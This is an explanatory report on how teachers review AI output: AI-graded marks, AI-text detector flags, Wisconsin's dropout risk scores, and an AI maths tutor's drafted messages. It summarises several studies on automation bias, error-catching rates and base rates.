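These averages do not show what share of teachers caught the wrong grade. Every teacher might have raised the 5 to about 6.5, or half might have raised it to 8 while the other half left it alone. A simple model of review that counts each error as either fixed or missed fits the first case badly. A teacher who raises a 5 to a 7, for example, has noticed the problem and corrected most of it, but the student still loses a point.

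Some of the gap may have causes other than poor checking. In their comments, teachers said they consider illness, learning difficulties and trouble at home when they grade. A teacher who gives a struggling student a 4 instead of a 2 out of kindness would count as two points wrong. Such kindness raises the weak script's mark towards the proposed 5 and the strong script's mark away from it, which may be why the gaps were larger for lenient marks under both labels. Teachers may also have thought that some of the five answers deserved more points than others, although the main result held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point. No group graded the work without seeing a proposed mark, so we can't tell how far from the fair mark these teachers would have been on their own.

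### Why a harsh AI mark might be more convincing

After grading, the teachers rated the supposed grader's intent, ability, reasoning, responsibility and fairness on a scale from −5 to 5. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, had already registered the search for such mechanisms as one of the study's two aims.

The researchers used *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through each rating. The method estimates how the label changes a rating and how that rating relates to the gap, then combines the two. In the harsh case, perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300 points, or 73%, and perceived responsibility for 0.143 points, or 47%. The shares total more than 100% because the researchers estimated each one separately and the ratings overlap. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers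 take harshness as a sign of competence.

This explanation is uncertain. The teachers gave their ratings after choosing a mark, so a teacher who left the 5 alone might have rated the grader highly to justify that choice. An unmeasured factor, such as how hurried the teacher was, could also have affected both the rating and the mark. Goulas and colleagues call the evidence suggestive for reasons like these.

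The explanation also fits poorly with another result in the same article. On average, teachers rated the colleague's ability above the AI's in both cases, though by less for harsh marks. If teachers defer to graders they think are able, they should have deferred less to the AI than to the colleague. The experiment is good evidence that the label affected how teachers treated harsh marks, but the reason is still unclear.

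Confidence with technology did not visibly protect teachers from the effect of the AI label, which widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.49 points among those who rated their own technological literacy highly. The effect was also clear among teachers younger than 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44) and those who taught humanities (0.53). It was small and could have been due to chance among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology.

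That does not prove that the groups differ, because an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the true effects are similar. Goulas and colleagues warn that the intervals overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age. The technology measure is also weak, since teachers rated themselves and the median answer was 4 out of 5. It measures confidence, which may have little to do with knowing how grading software fails. Still, this experiment does not support choosing a school's most confident technology users to check AI grades.

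### Teachers who distrust AI still defer to it

The same teachers were lukewarm about AI grading when asked directly. On the scale from −5 to 5, their agreement that AI can grade fairly averaged 0.03, their willingness to let it grade averaged −1.03, and their view of whether this was ethically acceptable averaged −1.33. Nearly half used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, so they were not avoiding AI in general.

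Three quarters of the teachers who wrote down reservations worried that AI would ignore a student's circumstances, and only a quarter raised technical limits. This may help explain how teachers can distrust AI grading and still defer to it. A teacher might object to AI grading because a machine makes no allowances for a student's circumstances, yet believe that it counts correctly. Such a teacher would expect harsh marks from a machine and so would not find them suspicious. The experiment did not test this idea, but it would also explain why the AI label did not make lenient marks more credible.

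The title of Monash University's press release for the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, goes well beyond the results. The teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when it was harsh, and they rated the AI less favourably. Schools should not take scepticism in a staff survey as evidence that staff will catch mistakes. They would learn more by giving teachers work with known marking errors and counting how many they fix.

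### Explanations and confidence tags

The Greek teachers saw only a number from the grader, without reasons. Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026), in *Smarter Together*, tested whether reasons help teachers judge an AI's marks. Their grading system, TC-MAG, marks short answers in primary mathematics by dividing the work among several AI agents, each with its own instructions. The first agent finds the relevant marking rules and the second writes a rubric. Two more mark the answer independently, and another settles any disagreement. The last agent labels the result as high or low confidence.

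Fourteen teachers with an average of 12 years' experience checked the system's work on 32 answers. For each one, a teacher could mark the answer alone, or ask to see the system's mark and then accept or replace it. Half the answers came with a staged explanation, which set out the marking rules, the rubric and the reasoning for each step. The other half had a short summary of why the student had lost marks.

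| Explanation | Confidence tag | Accepted the AI's mark | Overrode wrong marks | Overrode right marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | High | 84% | 57% | 5% |
| Staged | Low | 48% | 62% | 14% |
| Summary | High | 73% | 64% | 13% |
| Summary | Low | 38% | 69% | 36% |

The last two columns cover only cases in which the teacher chose to see the AI's mark. The second-to-last column is an upper limit on the catch rate, because a teacher can replace one wrong mark with another. The last column is the false override rate.

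Staged explanations led teachers to override fewer correct marks but did not help them find more errors. If anything, teachers overrode slightly fewer wrong marks when they saw the full reasoning. One teacher said in an interview that the AI was using the correct rubric, so its mark was probably correct too. But a program can apply the right rubric and still misread the answer, and the staged explanations seem to have made such misreadings easier to overlook.

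The reduction in false overrides is still valuable. By the earlier break-even formula, *f*/(*c* + *f*), reviewing marks tagged high-confidence would reduce errors if the machine's error rate was above about 8% with staged explanations, or 17% with summaries. In a separate test on 2,000 answers, TC-MAG got 16% of four-mark questions wrong but only 1.6% of one-mark questions. Checking the four-mark questions with staged explanations would therefore reduce errors, while rechecking every one-mark question could add more errors than it removes. This is a rough guide, because the study's rates combine easy and hard questions, and teachers probably make fewer false overrides on easy ones.

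A low confidence tag cut teachers' acceptance of marks by 36 percentage points with staged explanations and by 35 points with summaries. However, the share of wrong marks that teachers overrode rose by only 5 points in each case, while false overrides rose by 9 points with staged explanations and 23 points with summaries. Teachers who saw a low tag became more willing to override (in signal detection theory, they lowered their criterion), but no better at telling right marks from wrong ones.

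The tag can also mislead. One teacher asked, "If your AI isn’t 100% accurate, how is its confidence accurate?" Each set of 16 questions contained four wrong marks, two of them tagged high-confidence, so a teacher who checked only the low-confidence marks would have missed half of the errors. The researchers chose this mix for the experiment, so a school using such tags would need to know how often its own software's high-confidence marks are wrong.

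All of these rates come from a small number of decisions. Each set had only one correct mark with a low-confidence tag, so the 36% in the table comes from at most 14 decisions, and three of them could account for the whole difference from the 14% above it. The difference between 5% and 13% for high-confidence marks is more reliable, because each set had 11 correct marks with that tag. Geniebook, an education company with a commercial interest in the result, funded the work and employs two of the three researchers and all of the teachers.

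In tests of TC-MAG, the system agreed with the reference mark on 84% of answers to four-mark questions, compared with 72% for the company's teachers, who marked the same answers as part of their normal work. The teachers were often too generous, giving at least one mark to 60% of the answers that deserved none. On one-mark questions there was no significant difference. Yet before the study, nine of the 14 participants agreed strongly that they would probably be right if they disagreed with an AI's mark. That confidence may be misplaced for long word problems with partial credit, so a teacher who disagrees with the software on one should reread the rubric before replacing the mark.

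It helps to compare reasons as well as totals. Uma and colleagues saw two teachers take one mark off the same answer for different reasons. One objected only to the missing units, and the other objected to both the units and the way the answer was written. The next student included the right units but wrote the answer in the same unacceptable form. The teacher who had objected only to the units gave that student full marks, and a senior teacher ruled this wrong. Comparing only the two teachers' totals for the first answer would not have revealed their disagreement.

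### Checking one criterion at a time

A rubric can also break a large judgement into smaller ones that are easier to check. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested FeedbackWriter, a tool built on this idea, in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan in early 2025. The course had 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The assistants were not schoolteachers, but they had all earned top grades in the course and trained for a semester in giving feedback, and they had a detailed rubric.

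For each of about 35 rubric items, FeedbackWriter highlighted the relevant sentences in the essay, judged whether the student had met the requirement and drafted a comment. The assistants could reverse a judgement by clicking a box. The space for the final comment stayed empty until they inserted a suggestion or wrote their own, so no AI comment could reach a student by default.

The assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and reversed 11.3%. A University of Michigan news release, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, describes the assistants as agreeing with about 88% of the judgements. However, an assistant who kept a judgement may have checked it and agreed, or may have missed an error.

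An expert in the study independently marked 60 of the essays and disagreed with the AI on 15.4% of 2,100 judgements. If the expert was always right and the AI was wrong equally often in the rest of the course, the assistants caught at most roughly 73% of the AI's errors, and fewer if any of their reversals were mistaken. The paper also reports an average of 2.83 reversals per essay, which is only about 8% of judgements and would lower that maximum to about 52%. Either way, many errors probably got through, even with capable reviewers and a tool designed to make checking easy.

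The assistants said that the AI was usually too strict, and that they preferred this. "If it said it was good when it wasn’t, I might skip over something," one explained. It is easier to disprove a judgement that something is missing than a judgement that the student has met the requirement, because the reviewer needs to find only one sentence that meets the requirement, rather than notice what isn't there. For example, the rubric required students to identify almond milk and oat milk as "substitutes in consumption", but the AI often accepted "substitutes" alone, and only a reviewer who knew the economics would see that this was incomplete.

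This is consistent with the Greek results. The Greek teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague when a mark was too harsh, but lenient marks ended up further from the fair mark than harsh ones, whether teachers were told they came from an AI or a colleague. Teachers who check AI grades should therefore reread some of the work the AI passed, as well as the work it marked down.

The assistants made 4.74 reversals per first draft on the first assignment but only 0.67 on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics making the AI more accurate. For example, they replaced a vague item that called for "a thorough welfare analysis" with one that required students to explain why deadweight loss (the value lost when a market is inefficient) exists and to mention that it is large. The assistants may also have checked less carefully on the second assignment. They are unlikely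 to have grown complacent, because they swapped conditions between assignments, so those who used the AI on the second had not used it on the first. But because different people were checking, some may have been less inclined to reverse a judgement.

Clear rubrics are worth writing in any case. The researchers had to write down what the teaching staff knew from experience, such as which kinds of welfare the course had covered and which alternative answers were acceptable. If reviewers keep reversing the AI's decisions on a rubric item, that item probably needs rewriting, and one rewrite can prevent the same error in every later essay.

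Students who received feedback through FeedbackWriter scored about 5 percentage points, or half a standard deviation, higher on their second drafts. But the same AI process that had advised the assistants also scored the drafts, so students would have gained credit for following the AI's interpretation of the rubric even where it was wrong. The two groups did not differ significantly on a later test, which people graded without knowing which feedback each student had received. In the release, Xu Wang, one of the researchers, says such tools "can help students learn more effectively", but the test scores do not show this.

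The AI's judgements also helped the assistants find some of their own mistakes. When working without the AI, several realised while marking the final draft that they had missed an error in the first. Those who had its judgements said that a disagreement made them reread the passage and sometimes reconsider what the rubric meant. Using the tool did not reduce marking time.

### The errors that teachers report

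Nineteen teachers in Washington State tried an AI grading platform in their own classes during a seven-week pilot run by the University of Washington. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* reports usage data for 33 classrooms and 936 pieces of student work. In the median classroom, the AI graded 92% of what students handed in. Of the 13 teachers who returned a survey, 57% found the AI's feedback clear and useful, 24% found it vague or unhelpful, and 18% called it incorrect or misleading, with answers weighted so that each teacher counted equally.

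The teachers trusted the comments more than the scores. A marine biology teacher found that the AI had graded some students out of 20 on a 10-point assignment, and thought its comments were fairly accurate but its scores inconsistent. An engineering teacher found that the AI had deducted points for things that were not in the rubric. Teachers were interested in using the AI's grading as a quick first pass that they could adjust. *AI as a Teaching Partner* describes similar work with secondary teachers, some of whom rewrote the AI's comments in their own words and saw this as a chance to speak to the student more personally.

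We can't tell from this how many errors the teachers missed. Teachers can report only the errors they notice, and those are probably easier to spot than the rest. A score out of 20 on a 10-point assignment, for example, is much more noticeable than a 6 that should have been an 8. Measuring the share of errors that teachers catch requires someone else to grade the same work independently, as the expert in Michigan did.

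### Marking before seeing the machine's mark

All of these teachers were at risk of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number they have already seen. A teacher who starts from a proposed 5 may raise it only until it no longer seems unreasonable, and stop at 6 or 7. The number can also influence how the teacher reads. Someone who expects average work may look for faults to justify an average mark and pay less attention to what the student did well.

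Marking the work before seeing the machine's grade should reduce both effects. A teacher who writes down an 8 and then sees the machine's 5 has a three-point disagreement to explain, whereas a teacher who sees the 5 first may never form a separate view. The teacher who marks first may still give in to the machine's grade, and the teacher's own mark may be wrong.

The assistants in Michigan all reported judging each item themselves before checking what the AI had decided. Nobody verified this, and judging first would be hard to do consistently with the AI's decision already on the screen. In the practice round of their study, Uma and colleagues asked teachers for their own mark before revealing the AI's, to limit anchoring. They did not compare this with showing the AI's mark first, and in the main part of the study teachers could go straight to the AI's mark.

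So the case for marking first rests on a plausible mechanism that none of these studies tested directly on teachers. Two registered trials could help fill this gap, but neither had published results by early December 2026.

- Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to give about 1,500 teachers no AI suggestion, a suggested grade, or the same grade with a short explanation and some context. Some of the suggestions would be wrong.
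- Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to have 3,000 teachers mark a real handwritten answer. A third would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant set up to give either fair or harsh advice. The name on the student's work would also vary, to test for bias.

Unlike the earlier Greek experiment, both trials include teachers who mark without AI, so they should show how far the AI's advice shifts grades from what teachers would have given on their own. Neither plan describes a group that marks first and sees the AI's grade afterwards, so the trials probably won't show whether it is better for teachers to mark before or after seeing that grade. A future trial could easily add such a group.

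Marking every essay before looking at the machine's grades gives up most of the time that grading software is supposed to save. Teachers can instead mark a random sample this way and then compare. If the software gets 20% of essays wrong, a sample of 10 has an 89% chance of including at least one error. If it gets 5% wrong, the chance falls to 40%, so finding no errors in a sample of 10 is weak evidence that the software is accurate. Teachers in the same department could pool their samples to get a better estimate. They would also see whether the software tends to be too harsh or too generous, which is hard to notice when they see its grade first.

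## What must a teacher know to dismiss a software warning about a student?

A teacher who doubts a machine's grade can reread the work. Warnings are harder to check because they concern things the teacher can't see, such as who wrote an essay at home or whether a 13-year-old will finish high school. The harm from a mistake also varies: an honest student may be accused of cheating if a teacher believes a false report that an essay is AI-written, and a struggling student may miss out on help if a teacher dismisses a correct warning that the student may drop out.

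### What a detector's score means

AI-text detectors look for statistical signs that a language model wrote a text. Some measure how predictable each word is, because chatbots tend to pick more likely words than people do. Others are models trained on examples of human and machine writing. GPTZero, a popular commercial detector, estimates the probability that a text is human, AI-written or mixed, then reports the most likely category with a level of confidence. Its "AI written" category includes text that a person wrote and an AI rewrote, as Isley, Gaebler and Goel explain in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026).

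A score of "98% AI" is ambiguous. According to *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a reader might take it as the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI. The teacher needs to know how likely it is that this student broke the rules for this assignment. That likelihood depends partly on how many students are breaking them, which no detector can measure from one essay.

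### How many flagged students are innocent?

Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through a detector that flags 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others. These rates are invented.

| | If 10% are AI-written | If 3% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 100 | 30 |
| AI-written essays flagged | 80 | 24 |
| Other essays | 900 | 970 |
| Other essays flagged | 18 | about 19 |
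| Total flagged | 98 | about 43 |
| Share of flagged students who are innocent | 18% | 45% |

The 2% is the share of innocent students who get flagged, not the chance that a flag is wrong. Because far more students are innocent than guilty, the software can flag nearly as many innocent students as guilty ones.

If a detector flags 80% of AI-written essays and 2% of human-written ones, a flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by 40. A correct answer multiplies the odds that a student knows a skill in the same way. If 10% of essays are AI-written, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 40:9. If half are, it raises them from 1:1 to 40:1, and only about 2% of flagged students are innocent.

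A teacher needs the detector's two error rates, a rough estimate of how common AI use is on the assignment, and some arithmetic, but doesn't need to know how the detector is built. The prevalence of AI use is the hardest to estimate, but a teacher can try several values and see whether the conclusion changes. Teachers may also estimate it better than the software company can, because they know whether students wrote in class or at home and how much the grade mattered.

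False flags also accumulate. A student who hands in 20 honest essays a year would have a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag if the errors were random. They probably aren't, so a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may get several. A teacher who doesn't realise this could take the repeated flags as confirmation of cheating.

### How accurate are the detectors?

The best-known evidence against AI detectors is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%. *Who Wrote This?*, which recounts the experiment, cautions that the result may not apply to current systems.

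Leading commercial detectors now do much better on purely human writing. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. Counting only high-confidence "AI written" results, it flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before students could have used ChatGPT. They found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who took English tests. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also concludes that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers, but warns that accuracy depends on text length.

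A school can't assume that its detector is one of the accurate ones. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on academic papers from 2018 to 2022 by non-native writers, and false-positive rates ranged from under 1% to nearly 100% on the same texts. For Kazakh, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one freely available detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages. Another flagged a third of student reports and essays, and 87.6% of 50-word excerpts of human writing. A teacher therefore has to ask where an advertised error rate comes from and whether the test included writing like the students'.

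A different problem is that detectors can flag text that a person wrote and an AI then polished. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on 642 abstracts of published papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 1%. The researchers then had an AI model improve the prose of each abstract. GPTZero flagged 38% of the polished abstracts from the older group and 49% of those from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 64% and 80%.

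An AI had changed the wording, so those flags are not exactly errors. The instructions were to make the text sound more human, which goes further than fixing grammar. But a teacher who allows help with phrasing and forbids AI-generated ideas can't tell from the flag which kind of help a student used. To dismiss the flag or act on it, the teacher has to know what the assignment allowed, and the students should have known too.

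Students who want to cheat can avoid detection fairly easily. Karr and colleagues ran the AI-produced abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, and the two detectors then flagged fewer than 4% of them. If every student using AI in the 10% example did this, the detector would catch at most four of the 100 AI users while still flagging 18 innocent students. More than four fifths of the flags would be wrong, even though the false-positive rate would be the same.

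These studies measure false flags. They don't show how many students teachers falsely accuse, which depends on what teachers do after seeing a flag.

### Can teachers tell without a detector?

Experiments with earlier chatbots give little support for teachers overruling the detector based on their own reading of an essay. Waltzer, Cox and colleagues showed 69 high school teachers pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT, and asked which was the chatbot's. The teachers were right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for 140 high school students and 50% for guessing. Even confident teachers had trouble, according to UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*. Real marking is harder than this test, because essays don't come in pairs with exactly one known to be a chatbot's.

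In *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues mixed ChatGPT's texts with student essays, which is closer to real marking. Neither 89 novice teachers nor 200 experienced ones could reliably identify the ChatGPT texts, and both groups were overconfident, though there were some signs that the experienced teachers judged more accurately. A review of such experiments, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), includes one in which 60 trainee teachers scored 49.9%. *Harnessing AI in Secondary Education to Enhance Writing Competence* (2024) describes a test in which researchers submitted work written entirely by AI to real examinations at UK universities, and 94% of it went undetected.

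In *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays* (2024), markers who were surer whether a person or AI wrote an essay were generally right more often. But they were also more suspicious of essays with long dashes or numbered points, which plenty of people use. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) found that people often start with wrong ideas about AI writing, such as how rigid its style is. Being told immediately whether each guess was right improved both their accuracy and their sense of how accurate they were. Teachers rarely get such feedback in ordinary marking, since most suspicions are never confirmed or ruled out.

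In the admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied more recently, five officers each rated up to 100 essays, half of them probably AI-written. GPTZero flagged 67.8% of the essays that the officers thought were more likely written by AI than by a human. If GPTZero was right, an officer's suspicion roughly doubled the odds that an essay was AI-written, whereas a flag from the detector in the worked example multiplies them by 40. In a class where 10% of essays are AI-written, a suspicion that weak would be right about one time in five.

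A teacher's suspicion can harm a student even if the teacher never mentions it. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the analysis adjusted for the essays' measured quality and for whether GPTZero agreed. A teacher who does the same lowers a student's grade for an offence nobody has alleged, so the student has no chance to respond.

### What else can a teacher look at?

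If the detector and the teacher are both responding to style, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The same is true when two detectors agree. In Karr and colleagues' tests, GPTZero and Pangram agreed only moderately, but both tended to give higher scores to text with long words and academic vocabulary, so both could wrongly flag a student who writes that way. Teachers should look for evidence that doesn't depend on how the finished text sounds.

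Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision history, any AI use the student has disclosed and the student's own explanation. They didn't test how well these separate honest students from dishonest ones, so a teacher has to think about how each could mislead:

- **Drafts and revision history** can clear a student if they show an argument developing over several days, with false starts and reordered paragraphs. They are weaker evidence of guilt. A large block of pasted text may come from another document, and some students write on paper first. A determined cheat can also retype a chatbot's essay slowly.
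- **A conversation** about the essay tests whether the student understands it. The teacher could ask why the student chose an example, or what a particular sentence means. A good answer doesn't prove authorship, because a student can study an AI-written essay beforehand. A poor one may come from nerves, limited spoken English or the three weeks that have passed since the deadline.
- **Earlier work** gives the teacher something to compare, particularly if the student wrote it in class. But people write worse under time pressure, and they improve. Help from a parent or a tutor can change a student's style as abruptly as a chatbot can. Earlier homework may itself be AI-written, in which case a perfect match means nothing.

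The most useful evidence is whatever an honest student could easily produce and a dishonest one could not. Asking for it with an open question, such as "How did you write this?", avoids accusing the student before the teacher has grounds. Automation bias may lead a teacher who has just seen "98% AI" to mistake ordinary hesitation for a sign of guilt. Deciding before the meeting which answers would clear the student may help prevent this.

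### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Dropout warnings, unlike detector flags, are about something that hasn't happened yet. The most thorough study of one is *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), which examines the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) that Wisconsin launched in 2012. Each year DEWS gave middle-school students a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of graduating from high school on time. The model learned from earlier cohorts whose outcomes were known, using more than 40 facts about each student and school, including test scores, family income and race.

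The system then turned the score into a label. A student was high-risk if the score plus a margin of error, usually about three points, was below 78.5, and low-risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5. Everyone else was moderate-risk. State officials had picked 78.5 to balance the number of students in each category, so the cutoff doesn't mark any particular change in a student's prospects.

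| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | about 83% | nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | just under 70% |

The labels sorted students well, but more than two thirds of those labelled high-risk graduated on time. "High risk" meant that a student was more likely than others to drop out, so a teacher who read it as "will probably drop out" would have been wrong about most of these students.

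The scores were even easier to misread. In *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students had graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues compared the scores with actual graduation rates and found that they understated students' chances of graduating. White students who graduated at a rate of 80% typically had scores around 35, while non-white students with the same graduation rate typically had scores nearer 60. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have reached white students before non-white students who were equally at risk.

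Discovering this required comparing several years' scores with graduation records, which the state could do but a classroom teacher couldn't. No teacher could have found it by knowing the students well or by studying how the model worked. Teachers can reasonably ask the supplier of a warning system for a table showing what happened to students at each score, broken down by group.

High school counsellors were the main users of DEWS and consulted it to decide which new ninth-graders to see first. Evidence on how staff understood its labels comes mainly from journalists. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, writes that The Markup's investigation found that educators lacked proper training in what the labels meant or how to respond, and that students found the labels stigmatising. The state described DEWS as a starting point for inquiry and,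 in a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin, said that the system used the past to predict the future "in order to change course in the present".

### Did the warnings change anything?

Teachers can't easily tell from the predictions alone whether a warning system changed students' outcomes. If a warning leads a school to help a student who then graduates, the warning will look like a mistake. A teacher who stops trusting the system because "most of the students it flagged were fine" may be counting students it helped as errors.

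Perdomo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing students on either side of the cut-off. Students just below and just above it were almost the same, but only those below got the high-risk label and priority for help. Among 1,888 students within a point of the cut-off, the label raised the on-time graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the true effect could be large or nil. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect on students far below the cut-off, whom schools might have noticed anyway.

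One likely reason the benefit is uncertain is that schools lacked the guidance and resources to use the labels to help students. Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They built a model using only school and district data. Of the 11% of students it ranked most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for a model that also used individual data. Five high schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction suspended DEWS to look for tools that better met schools' needs.

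Results elsewhere vary with what schools do after the warning:

- In a 2014–15 trial in 73 Midwestern high schools, which Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) report in *Getting students on track for graduation*, an early warning program reduced chronic absence from 14% to 10% of students and course failure from 26% to 21%. It made no difference to the share of students short of the credits they needed.
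- In Guatemala, a program that cost under $3 per student cut dropout after primary school by 1.3 percentage points, according to *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention* (2021).
- Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised graduation by 7 points.
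- Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026), in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*, found graduation rates 0.8 points higher where schools updated their risk scores several times a year. Those schools may have differed in other ways. In a small survey, 39% of schools using the system said they used no data at all when intervening with students.

Even intensive help can do little to raise graduation rates. *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment* (Dee, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a well-established support program with 2,528 students in two disadvantaged urban districts. The overall effect on graduation was small and could have been due to chance.

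### Doubting the prediction or the remedy

A teacher who disagrees with a dropout warning may doubt that the student is at risk, or may accept the risk but doubt that the planned help will reduce it. To dispute the risk, the teacher needs information that the model lacks. Wisconsin's DEWS relied on the previous year's records, and a teacher might know that a student missed 25 days that year because of an operation and has since recovered. A general feeling that the student will be fine is a much weaker reason. Most staff interviewed in small Montana schools said they knew their students well, yet still found their warning system worth using. The lack of a warning doesn't show that a student is safe, either. A blank DEWS score meant only that the state had too little data, which could easily happen with a student who had just moved.

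A teacher has more reason to doubt the remedy than the warning when the warning fits what the teacher sees but the help on offer doesn't fit the cause. A student who misses school to look after a younger brother won't benefit from an after-school tutoring club, and may fall further behind if the school insists on it. The teacher has to find out why the student is absent, which can't be learned from the risk score. If half the class has a high-risk label, the prediction may well be right, and the remedy may have to be more staff or money for the school.

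How sure a teacher should be before acting depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, *B* the good that acting does if it is true, and *C* the harm that acting does if it is false. Acting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

**p > C / (B + C)**

A teacher who thinks that punishing an innocent student is 19 times as bad as letting a guilty one go should be at least 95% sure before imposing a penalty. When a tenth of essays are AI-written, a flagged essay in the worked example has at most an 82% chance of being one of them, so the flag alone can't justify a penalty. It does justify asking how the student wrote the essay, because a friendly question does an innocent student little harm.

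For a dropout warning, the harm from a false alarm is usually smaller. A 30% chance of not graduating on time is ample reason to spend 15 minutes talking to a student, even though the student will probably graduate anyway. But *B* is the benefit of the help the school actually provides, so if that help does nothing, *B* is zero and even a perfectly accurate warning is no reason to refer the student for it.

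## What do teachers change in lessons and messages written by AI?

A teacher can read every word of a message or lesson plan written by AI before a student sees it, whereas a dropout score gives the teacher little to inspect. In the best-documented case, teachers who did this found very few false statements and mostly changed things that were true but didn't suit the student. Teachers can't detect some other faults by reading a single text, however carefully they read it.

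### Supervising an AI tutor

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (McKee, Groot and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that Google and Eedi, a British education company, ran in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. For seven weeks, 165 students aged 13 to 15 used Eedi's mathematics platform in class. When a student got the first question of a short unit wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 students, this was a pre-written hint matched to their wrong answer. The other 74 entered a text chat with one of 17 tutors, all qualified and experienced teachers.

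For each session, the platform randomly assigned the tutor either to write the messages alone or to supervise LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model adapted for teaching. In supervised sessions, LearnLM drafted each message, and the tutor could approve, edit or replace it. Tutors were told to revise a draft until they would be satisfied sending it themselves.

LearnLM's task was easier than that of most classroom chatbots. Each wrong option in Eedi's multiple-choice questions corresponds to a known misconception, so the prompt (LearnLM's instructions) could include the question, the student's answer and an explanation of the probable mistake. The prompt also included instructions to guide the student with short Socratic questions and never give away the answer. McKee and colleagues caution that the results offer limited evidence about subjects that depend on interpretation,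 such as history or literature.

The tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) without edits. If changes of one or two characters also count as approval, the figure is 76.4%. The median edit changed 59 characters, or a few words. After the trial, the researchers sorted the 926 edits and rewrites by their apparent purpose.

| Main reason for the edit | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | A student had the right answer and the draft asked why it was right. The tutor gave the explanation instead. |
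| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | The draft asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant on a graph. The tutor asked how many students were in the class. |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% | The draft began with "Okay". The tutor changed it to "Great". |

Nearly two thirds of the edits changed pacing or tone. To make them, a tutor had to judge whether a 14-year-old was still thinking or had lost patience, and what that student would find encouraging. Many of the clarity edits also drew on teaching knowledge. The question about the graph, for example, had no errors but was harder to follow than it needed to be. None of the published examples required the tutor to know how a language model works.

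These categories are inferences from the text, since nobody asked the tutors for their reasons as they edited. Another AI model proposed the first set of labels, which researchers refined and two expert tutors checked. The interviews do support the main finding. All five tutors interviewed said that LearnLM's questions could go on too long. One described students who had the answer, knew why it was right, and wanted to know if they could go.

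Some of the faults came from LearnLM's instructions. The prompt included an instruction to use "a creative variety of emojis", and tutors kept deleting the emojis. It also allowed LearnLM to "dig deeper" after a correct answer, in case the student had guessed. A tutor wanted to greet students who had come back for more help, but LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions. As with Michigan's vague rubric items, one change to the instructions could have prevented many of these edits.

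### The errors that tutors caught

The researchers found no harmful content and five factual errors, which they give as 0.1% of the drafts:

- A draft had 2 where the tutor put 3, in a question about the highest common factor of 6 and 9.
- The Chinese word for "triangle" appeared in an English message.
- A draft asked for three numbers when there were two.
- A draft said that the student had chosen "Certain", when the student had chosen "Impossible".
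- A draft gave the value of a student's answer as 0.3 instead of 0.5.

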